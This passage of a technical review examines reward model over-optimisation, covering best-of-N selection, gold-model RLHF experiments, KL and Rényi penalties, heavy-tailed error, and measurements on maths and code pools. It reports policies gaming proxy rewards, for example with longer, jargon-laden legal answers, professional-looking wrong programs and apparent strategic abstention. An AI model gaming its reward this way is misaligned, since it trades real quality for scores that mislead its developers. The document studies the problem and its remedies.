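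However, the best of the 100,000 mutations is likely to be an improvement of about 11 units. An organism with that mutation has an 86% chance of being in the top 1,000 but only a 0.2% chance of coming first, because the top phenotype is nearly always due more to noise. Strict selection therefore slows adaptation by discarding variety needed in later rounds. With a single parent, the next generation starts from one genotype and again improves by about 1.33 units, whereas a group of 1,000 parents usually includes the exceptional genotypes, whose descendants can take over the population.

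Nothing comparable happened in the simulations of firms with randomly drawn newcomers, because the newcomers' skill didn't depend on who had survived. New errors protect a selector who adds rounds of the same strictness, but making every round stricter may still not help in the long run. The evolutionary model is highly idealised, with one trait under selection and a fixed number of offspring per parent, so it can't be used to estimate how often natural populations are past the turning point.

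### Which errors turned down within 512 draws

In best-of-N, each candidate has one score and nothing carries over. Gui and colleagues simulated 162 conditions, combining nine types of error, six correlations and three distributions of true value. These include the simulations described earlier, with uniform true values and t-distributed errors. For each condition, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a downturn only if true value peaked before 512 draws and then fell by a statistically clear amount.

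| Distribution of true value | Downturn | Highest at 512 draws | Plateau or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Two values, equally likely | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Normal | 17 | 31 | 6 |

With uniform true values, the 24 downturns already described all occurred with t-distributed errors with up to six degrees of freedom, while normal errors, Laplace errors and errors proportional to true value produced none. Downturns were rarer when true values were normally distributed, because true values then had no upper limit and a very high score could come from a candidate with a very high true value.

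Reversals occurred in 69 of the 162 conditions, but this is not an estimate of how common they are in practice. Six of the nine error types were t-distributions, and a different choice of error types would have given a different total.

The map is more useful for judging how much true value is lost by selecting from too many draws. With uniform true values scaled to a standard deviation of 1, errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected true value peaked at 12 draws and was 0.50 lower at 512. Raising the correlation to 0.95 moved the peak to 32 draws and reduced the loss to 0.30. With the same correlation but six degrees of freedom, the peak came at 128 draws and the loss was only 0.02.

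With uniform true values, errors with 10 degrees of freedom produced no clear downturn within 512 draws, and neither did those with 30, although both are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues give an approximate rule for where the peak should come when the error is large compared with the range of true values. For ν degrees of freedom, the best number of draws is about

1 / Pr(T > √ν),

where T follows the standard t-distribution. An error of √ν marks the point beyond which the density starts to fall more slowly in proportional terms, so the peak comes roughly when the selector has drawn enough candidates to expect one error that large. For one, three and five degrees of freedom, the rule gives 4, 11 and 26 draws. Exact calculations for a true value of 0 or 1 give 5, 11 and 22 to 24.

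For 10 degrees of freedom, the rule gives about 200 draws, so any fall before 512 would probably be too small to measure. For 30, it gives about 330,000. An experimenter who stopped at 512 draws would see the same steady improvement as with normal error and no sign of the later decline.

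## Experiments that optimise against a learned reward model

The researchers who simulated firms and organisms chose the distribution of the errors, but a reward model's errors arise from its training, and nobody knows their distribution in advance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model, or policy, towards answers the reward model scores highly. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a pattern that recurs in practice, in which the reward keeps climbing during training while the policy's scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

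### A gold model in place of people

Measuring such a decline precisely would take a very large number of human comparisons at many stages of training. Gao and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments are the starting point for this research, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

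They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout. They used either best-of-N, with N as high as 60,000, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero.

To express the amount of optimisation, they used KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. If the starting policy gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the optimised policy gives it with probability π(y), then

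KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all answers.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand times has moved log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If it instead gives that answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, it has moved 0.014 nats. Best-of-N moves a policy by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and 10 nats for 60,000.

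### The fitted curves

Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the gold score with two coefficients, α and β, writing d for the square root of KL. The peaks and the returns to baseline can be calculated from these formulas.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
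| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the score is back to baseline | α/β | e^(α/β) |

A larger α means a steeper rise, and a larger β means an earlier fall. If α were four times β, best-of-N would peak at 4 nats (about 150 draws) and return to the baseline at 16 nats (about 24 million draws).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy while β shrank as the proxies grew, so larger proxies gave a later and higher peak.

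More training data for the proxy helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

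Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in gold score.

### What the regression formula rules out

Gao and colleagues then asked how far regression to the mean could explain this result. Their formula for the expected gold score at a given proxy score is the weighted average from the normal example. Assuming a normally distributed true value, they prove that the formula holds exactly for normal error and approximately for error confined to a very narrow range. The formula gives a straight upward line, so the observed fall in gold score means that either the error breaks the formula's assumptions or regression isn't the only effect.

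The inference is sound, and for bounded error it doesn't need the approximation. When true value is normal, the argument that gave the slope under normal error also shows that the expected error rises with the score at a rate of Var(X | U = s) / Var(V), so expected true value rises at 1 minus that rate. If the error never differs from its average by more than one standard deviation of true value, the rate cannot exceed 1 and the score curve cannot fall. More generally, the observed fall rules out any independent error with a log-concave density, whatever the distribution of true value.

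Under both methods, the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and the fitted α as the amount of regression. The normal example with equal variances shows why. There, a policy with the highest possible expected score for its KL has an expected score of 2d and an expected true value of d, so both lines are straight, α is 1 and β is 0. However, the gap between the slopes depends on the scale of the proxy scores, since halving them all would close it without changing any choices.

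Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the proxy failing on answers unlike those in its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The 2022 version of the paper includes this interpretation of β, but the 2023 conference version keeps only the interpretation of α. When a reader of the online summary doubted that the effects separate so neatly, Leo Gao replied that some of the regression effect does separate cleanly but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

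Beyond d = α/β, the fitted formula puts the best-of-N curve below the baseline, and the curve keeps falling without limit. Independent error can never take best-of-N below the baseline, however heavy its tail, so if the formula held that far out, the error would have to depend on true value.

### How a KL penalty changes the problem

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises E[U] − w·KL for some weight w. They hope that keeping the policy close to its starting point will keep it where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues studied when this works.

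The best policy under the penalty has a simple form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(U/w), so relaxing the penalty moves probability smoothly towards higher scores. Write h for 1/w. A small increase in h changes each answer's weight in proportion to how far its score is from the current average, so the expected true value changes at the rate

dE[V]/dh = Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X),

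where the variance and covariances are those among the answers the current policy gives.

If the error is independent of true value at the start, it stays independent, because exp(U/w) splits into one factor for V and another for X. Their covariance is then zero, so relaxing the penalty never lowers expected true value. This holds even for the two-valued errors that made a stricter cut-off harmful. The result requires only a tail light enough for the weights to have a finite total. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value has no upper limit and both tails are light, expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero.

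Dependent error can still cause harm. Suppose a policy gives a careful answer 90% of the time and a flashy one 10% of the time. The careful answer has a true value of 0.8 and a score of 0.4, while the flashy one has a true value of 0.4 and a score of 0.7. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy gives the flashy answer 69% of the time. Expected true value drops from 0.76 to 0.52, even though the policy has moved only 1 nat. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similarly small example in which a reward that looked predictive during training leads RLHF to produce acceptable answers less often.

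### Very high reward at almost no distance

The KL penalty can fail in a different way when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. They construct such a policy by raising the total probability of answers with reward above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. These answers are rare, but each has a reward above t, so together they add about c or more to the average.

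Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is t^(−3), and take c = 10:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it at the start | Chance afterwards | Gain in average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

The gain stays the same while the distance shrinks towards zero. With exponential rewards averaging 1, the same method would gain about 10 at a distance of about 10 nats at every threshold, because extreme rewards are much rarer to begin with.

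A policy that has hardly moved gives nearly the same answers as before, so it can't have gained much true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, its expected gain goes to zero along with the KL. This part of the argument doesn't require independence. They call this return to the baseline "catastrophic Goodhart", which they define as a result no better than not optimising at all. The developer loses whatever milder optimisation would have gained, but the theorem doesn't imply that the policy becomes worse than it was before training.

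It also does not show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow, which might still allow large gains in true value. They worry more about developers holding KL fixed. A policy can then raise its average reward by making its exploits more extreme, but only if it exploits less often or reduces quality elsewhere. Once the average reward is large, reducing quality yields far more reward than exploiting less often, so true value falls. They argue for this with a toy model, not a proof.

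In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. The order-2 version is the logarithm of Σ π(y)²/π₀(y). By this measure, the three policies in the table would be 11.5, 13.8 and 16.1 nats from the start, so more extreme exploits would be penalised more, not less. In their experiments, stronger Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores closer together than KL did. The researchers produced the extreme rewards deliberately, by stretching the reward distribution or attacking the reward model, so the experiments test the remedy but don't measure how common the problem is.

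### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to how developers use a reward model.

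Pythia's rewards for random sequences and Starling's rewards for Llama's texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for random sequences had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the plots were inconclusive about whether the distribution was heavy-tailed in the technical sense. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models are consistent with light-tailed error.

A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for high-reward sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence had a reward of only 2.24, and Llama's probability of writing it was about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, best-of-N could choose from about 1.7 million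 samples. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out more extreme rewards.

These experiments measure the reward, which is true value plus error, not the error alone. A light-tailed reward is still good evidence of a light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would also appear in the reward unless a heavy tail in the true value cancelled it. However, two models are a small sample, and both are weak by current standards.

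If error is light-tailed, the fall that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on true value, so searching for answers with large errors may lead to answers with features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models, used in the earlier experiments, may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how selection can fail when the error depends on true value, even if the tails are light and the error averages zero at every true value. True value is standard normal, and the error is zero except for candidates with true values between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with a variance of 4. Under strict selection, nearly all the winners come from this group. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected true value as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favours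 the candidates with the highest true values within the group. Almost none of the winners has a true value above 1.

### How well a gold model represents true value

A gold model makes the experiment affordable and the fall easy to measure, but a high gold score doesn't guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the winner was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

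Gao and colleagues regard this gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. It could make the measured fall too small, because their proxies learned from the gold model and have the same general design. The proxies may therefore share some of its mistakes, and exploiting a shared mistake raises both scores. The measured fall could also be too large if the gold model underrates good answers that look unusual.

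*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the same problem with stories. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. In one of the most highly rated sets of machine-written stories, 94% began with the same line. A different, larger model compared the two best policies from each of two experiments and agreed with the gold model in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

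### Answers that selection would never meet

Training can move a policy much further than best-of-N can. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used PPO to train policies to more than 200 nats from the initial policy. Best-of-N would need about 10⁸⁷ draws to move a policy that far.

The starting policy could in principle write any of the trained policy's answers, but the probabilities are so low that no practical amount of sampling would produce them. The reward model's training data probably contained nothing like them. Its accuracy on ordinary answers, and the score curve estimated from those answers, are therefore weak evidence about how it will score the answers that training produces.

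The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a fixed distance d is split into k equal rounds and the coefficients stay the same. Adding up k rounds of length d/k gives

d(α − β log d + β log k),

so k rounds add β·d·log k to the final gold score. The gain comes entirely from the β term. Fresh comparisons do nothing about the part of the curve that they read as regression.

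Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of reward-model training and policy optimisation, using a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 million and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high KL. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, and most methods gained little after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained with every method.

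Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy every time and training it against the improved reward model was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round's endpoint failed to recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula for k rounds doesn't cover this, because it splits one fixed distance into short steps, while Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length.

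### Replications and corrections since 2025

Newer experiments have reproduced the fall with other training methods. Raychev and colleagues used online direct preference optimisation, in which the policy repeatedly writes two answers and learns from a judge's choice between them. The judges were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the gold model's labels. Some judges chose immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. One policy trained under a reasoning judge rose to a gold Elo rating of 803 and then dropped to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later version.

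Some runs fell less. From peak to end, ratings dropped by an average of 130 points under reasoning judges and 60 under the other judges. The 60-point drop may partly reflect the optimizer's curse, since each peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings and so tends to be an overestimate. Several of the most successful runs peaked at or near the last measurement, and longer training might have revealed a later fall.

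Two of their results qualify the 2022 findings. Under reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end, at about step 460. Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size, although they compared only two sizes and measured distance in nats instead of steps. A judge's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well it would train a policy. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but policies trained by the other judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

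Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of comparison data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. They selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, so their law has yet to be tested on trained policies.

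The proxy in their proof scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. Any policy's expected score then equals its expected true value, so allowing more KL can produce a plateau but never a reversal. A reversal requires a proxy whose scores are wrong on average, not just noisy, for some of the answers it ranks highly. Fresh comparisons on those answers can correct this kind of error.

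*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model for legal reasoning against a proxy reward and measured true value by correct answers instead of a gold model. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and answered only 4 correctly that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

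In accuracy, this is a reversal below baseline. But on a signed measure of accuracy, the true reward stayed near zero during training, and the paper interprets the behaviour as strategic abstention, so the size of the harm depends on how one values declining to answer. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007. If that were the KL between complete answers, accuracy on the same questions could have changed by at most 6 percentage points, by a standard bound called Pinsker's inequality. The figure is probably an average per token, in which case it can't be compared with the distances in the earlier experiments or taken as evidence that even a tiny movement is dangerous.

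KL penalties now seem less important than they did in 2022. Gao and colleagues already found that a penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training works without an explicit KL penalty, and argues that a penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy without correcting it.

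Experiments on several model families, with at least two training methods, have established that gold scores can fall during training. The cause is less certain. A fall that stops above the baseline could come from heavy-tailed independent error or from dependent error. A fall below the baseline suggests dependent error or damage from the training process itself, since PPO can degrade a policy for reasons unrelated to the reward. Gold-model experiments are well suited to separating these explanations because the proxy and gold scores are both available for every answer, so researchers can check the tail and the spread of the proxy's errors at each level of gold score.

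## Measurements of best-of-N selection on recorded answers

A gold model may share the mistakes of the proxy it is meant to check. Researchers don't need a gold model for mathematics and programming problems, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run code against tests. They record a pool of answers to each problem, label every answer right or wrong, and score them all with a reward model. They can then use the same pool to compute the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to the size of the pool.

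Suppose the pool for a problem holds K answers, and we draw N of them without replacement. The answer ranked j-th from the bottom wins if the draw includes it and the other N − 1 answers all come from the j − 1 below it. This has probability

C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the labels with these weights gives the exact accuracy for that pool. If five answers in ascending order of score are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong, best-of-N is right 40% of the time for N = 1, then 50%, 40%, 20% and 0%.

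Because the answers stay the same, any difference between two reward models' results must come from their scores. However, the measurement gets noisier as N approaches K, because at N = K it depends only on the top-scoring answer to each problem.

### Failures in code generation

Gui and colleagues took their largest set of pools from PPE, a public benchmark with 32 answers to each problem and about 500 problems per task. Four language models wrote the answers. The five tasks cover mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gives 65 combinations.

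For each pairing, they compared the four top-scoring answers to each problem with all 32. The top four were right less often than the full 32 in six pairings, all on the Python task, MBPP+.

| Reward model | How often a right program outscores a wrong one | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
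| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear peak followed by a fall. Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron did worse than a random pick from the start. The evidence for the other two was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

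The four models with a best N of 1 are the four that usually score a wrong program above a right one. This fits the earlier result that a second draw helps only if the model scores the right answer above the wrong one more than half the time. These four models therefore fail because they rank poorly in general, which a developer could discover with two answers per problem. Eurus is closer to the reversals in the proofs. Its ranking accuracy is 54%, so a second draw can have added only about 2 points, and by N = 32 it was therefore probably below the baseline too.

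The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four programs were right 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also did better than average with some language models and worse with others. A value of N that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for its successor.

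The wrong programs with high scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to define the requested function and document it. This is consistent with reward models giving higher scores to code that looks professional, but Gui and colleagues did not test whether these features caused the high scores.

Six failures in 65 may understate how often accuracy falls. The 95% interval for Eurus's loss was 1.8 to 10.0 points, so the study could easily have missed a 3-point fall. All 13 reward models also date from 2024 or earlier.

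### A failure that depended on the input format

In a more controlled experiment, Gui and colleagues had one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school-level problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the problem and once without it. Only one of the 16 resulting curves had a statistically clear fall, the one for the reward model Tulu-3 8B scoring MATH-500 answers without the problems.

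The obvious explanation is that a reward model can't score an answer accurately without the question. To test this explanation, the same answers were scored again, first with the placeholder "[Question omitted]" and then with a question from a different problem.

| What Tulu-3 8B received | How often a right answer outscores a wrong one | Accuracy of the top 1% compared with average | Best N | Loss by N = 256 |
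|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points |

Only the loss of 6.0 points is statistically clear. The reward model did nearly as well with the placeholder as with the real question, so missing information alone can't explain the failure.

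The answer-only version also presented the answer as a message from the user, whereas the other versions presented it as the assistant's reply to a user message. This change of role is a plausible cause, but no version combined it with the real question, so the experiment can't show whether the change alone would do harm.

Some of the 3.1-point deficit could also come from formatting instead of bad mathematics. The grading program looks for a final answer in a box, and in the failing version, the top 1% of answers were 2.6 points less likely to contain one.

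Twelve of the other 15 curves also had their highest point before N = 256, but none then fell by more than 1.1 points. A flat curve measured with noise will usually have its highest point somewhere in the middle, so these results are compatible with plateaus. For most of these reward models, drawing more than a few dozen answers made little measurable difference.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

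Yano and colleagues used a public dataset with much larger pools. It covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contests. Six reward models that ranked highly on a standard benchmark scored the answers.

Yano and colleagues report the average and variance of the scores that six reward models gave to three sets of answers, for 18 combinations of model and set. Right answers had the higher average in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, both were true in 71% of cases. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-N with this pattern first improves and then fails as N increases. They take the pattern as a sign that reward hacking may be frequent in practice.

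Yet average accuracy kept rising for all four reward models for which they tabulate it:

| Reward model | N = 32 | N = 512 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RewardBench 2) | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% |

One reason is that a larger variance among wrong answers implies an eventual fall but doesn't determine how soon it comes. We can estimate that by putting the published averages into the turning-point formula from the section on dependent error. For MATH answers by Llama 3 8B, wrong answers should catch up after about 4 draws under the reward model RAMO, but only after roughly 25,000 under Skywork Qwen3 8B. For MATH answers by an older model, Pythia 12B, it should take more than 10⁸⁰ draws under Skywork Qwen3 8B. All three cases fit the pattern,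 but only the first would matter to most developers.

The variance can also be misleading about the upper tail. For GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail below the average than above it under all six reward models. Part of their extra variance therefore came from very low scores, which best-of-N selection never picks. In a test on Pythia's answers with Skywork Qwen3 8B, a normal distribution fit the wrong answers' scores acceptably for only about 9% of problems. The 71% is therefore the share of problems that meet a theoretical condition, and many of them may never show a fall in practice.

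### Why the two studies give different impressions

Gui and colleagues checked whether average accuracy on a task fell, whereas Yano and colleagues focused on single problems. The average can rise while accuracy on many individual problems falls. If best-of-N accuracy rises from 50% to 100% on one problem and falls from 50% to 20% on another, the average rises from 50% to 60%. A developer who must use the same N for every problem should look at the average, but one who can set N for each problem would gain from finding the problems where accuracy falls.

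A recorded pool also exaggerates falls in accuracy on single problems. When N equals the size of the pool, accuracy on each problem is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the top-scoring answer is right. Suppose a good reward model gives the top score to a right answer on 70% of problems. Accuracy on the other 30% then ends at zero, even if average accuracy never falls. Researchers who picked out those problems afterwards would see accuracy collapse in that group.

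This complicates a striking result from Yano and colleagues, who report separate figures for cases where reward hacking occurs but don't explain how they identified those cases. With Skywork Qwen3 1.7B, accuracy in these cases was 15.8% at N = 32 and 16.3% at N = 256, but only 3.7% at N = 8,192. With 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000 answers, the highest-scoring answer in the pool is selected more than half the time. If the researchers chose these cases because accuracy fell as N increased, that choice accounts for some of the drop, just as patients selected for one high blood pressure reading tend to have lower readings later.

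Pool size doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The tabulated averages rose all the way to 8,192 draws, and they should have fallen in the larger pools if reversals of the average were common just beyond 32. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, because Yano and colleagues used stronger reward models than the ones that failed on Python programs. Their data include programming contests, but the tabulated averages combine all the tasks, so accuracy could have fallen on code without lowering the averages. Yano and colleagues also mention some combinations of dataset and language model where average accuracy fell, and describe RAMO as especially prone to reward hacking.

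The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible. With a reasonably accurate reward model, average accuracy on a task usually rises or levels off over the tested range. The average clearly reverses in certain pairings. Accuracy falls more often on single problems, but nobody has yet measured how often without the complications above.

### When the curve has a single peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true value has at most one turning point for best-of-N and some similar methods. If true value peaks only once as N grows, the best N is easy to find.

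They state this for any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose answers in the bottom half of scores are worth 0, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 1, those between the 90th and 99th are worth 0, and the top 1% are worth 1. The expected true value of the winner is then

1 − 0.5^N + 0.9^N − 0.99^N.

| N | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected true value | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

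The curve turns twice. The shape-transfer theorem of Gui and colleagues gives the correct condition, that the score curve itself turns at most once.

This matters for HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for choosing N. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. After converting each score to a percentile u, it looks for the N at which a small increase would make no difference:

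∫ Q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is again the expected true value at percentile u. The expression after Q(u) is the rate at which the weight on percentile u changes as N grows. It is positive above the percentile e^(−1/N) and negative below it. At N = 10 the boundary is at about the 90th percentile, so raising N moves weight from the bottom 90% of answers to the top 10%. In the example with two turns, the equation has two solutions, and one of them is close to the worst N for anyone drawing more than one answer. A developer should therefore check the whole curve before trusting a solution.

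Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods in two settings. In the first, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the true values so that, among the top-scoring answers, true value fell as the proxy score rose. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned softer form of selection achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-N with about 50 or more draws.

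The second setting had 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Small proxy models were trained on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted in some runs. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, and in others the proxy matched the gold model so poorly that it was best not to select. These experiments show that reversal can occur with trained proxies at values of N that people could use. They are poor evidence about how often it happens with better proxies, because these had only 44 million parameters and were sometimes trained on corrupted labels.

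### Limiting the number of draws

The simplest remedy is to cap N. Gui and colleagues split the problems for each pairing in half. If the top four answers in one half were worse than average, they chose the best cap for that half and tested it on the other half.

The caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32 across the six failing pairings. The average gain across all 65 pairings was 0.9 points, because most needed no cap. For four of the six failing pairings, the best N was 1, so most of the gain came from ignoring the reward model. A softer rule, which chose among all 32 answers with a probability that increased with rank, raised accuracy about as much as the caps did.

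On these data, a reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the quality of its top four answers did, so a developer may not need a special test of the tail to identify such pairings. The spread of the scores alone was a poor predictor.

Choosing a cap this way requires labelled answers, but the early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues does not. As answers arrive, the rule fits two normal distributions to their scores and treats the one with the higher average as the right answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the rule uses the turning-point formula to estimate when wrong answers will catch up, and stops sampling at that point, but never before 32 answers.

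With a planned limit of 8,192 draws, the rule needed 21% to 32% fewer answers and changed overall accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 points, so its main benefit was reducing computation. In the cases with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9% for Skywork Qwen3 1.7B, but stopping at 32 draws would have given 15.8%. For the four reward models in the table, the rule recovered between about a quarter and just under half of the loss from peak accuracy.

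The rule depends on right answers having the higher average score, as they did for 89% of the problems. For Starling and the other reward models that usually gave higher scores to wrong Python programs, the rule would probably have classed the wrong programs as right and offered little protection.

### Regularised and pessimistic selection

Other remedies let N grow but limit how far selection can favour rare, high-scoring answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. It penalises a policy for making answers much more likely than they were originally. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in likelihood and so is largest for extreme changes.

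Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can be suboptimal for maximising expected true value, and that their method avoids the decline at large N. Sriraman and Block report that, in practice, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the new method, because it was more accurate or needed fewer answers.

Sriraman and Block argue that the theory used the wrong measure of success. They judge a policy by its win rate, how often people would prefer its answer to one from the original model. They prove that, by this measure, no method with the same information can have a much better worst-case guarantee than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

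The two results differ because a terrible answer loses only one comparison, however terrible it is. Win rate is a reasonable measure for the style of a chatbot's replies but less suitable where a rare failure could do serious harm.

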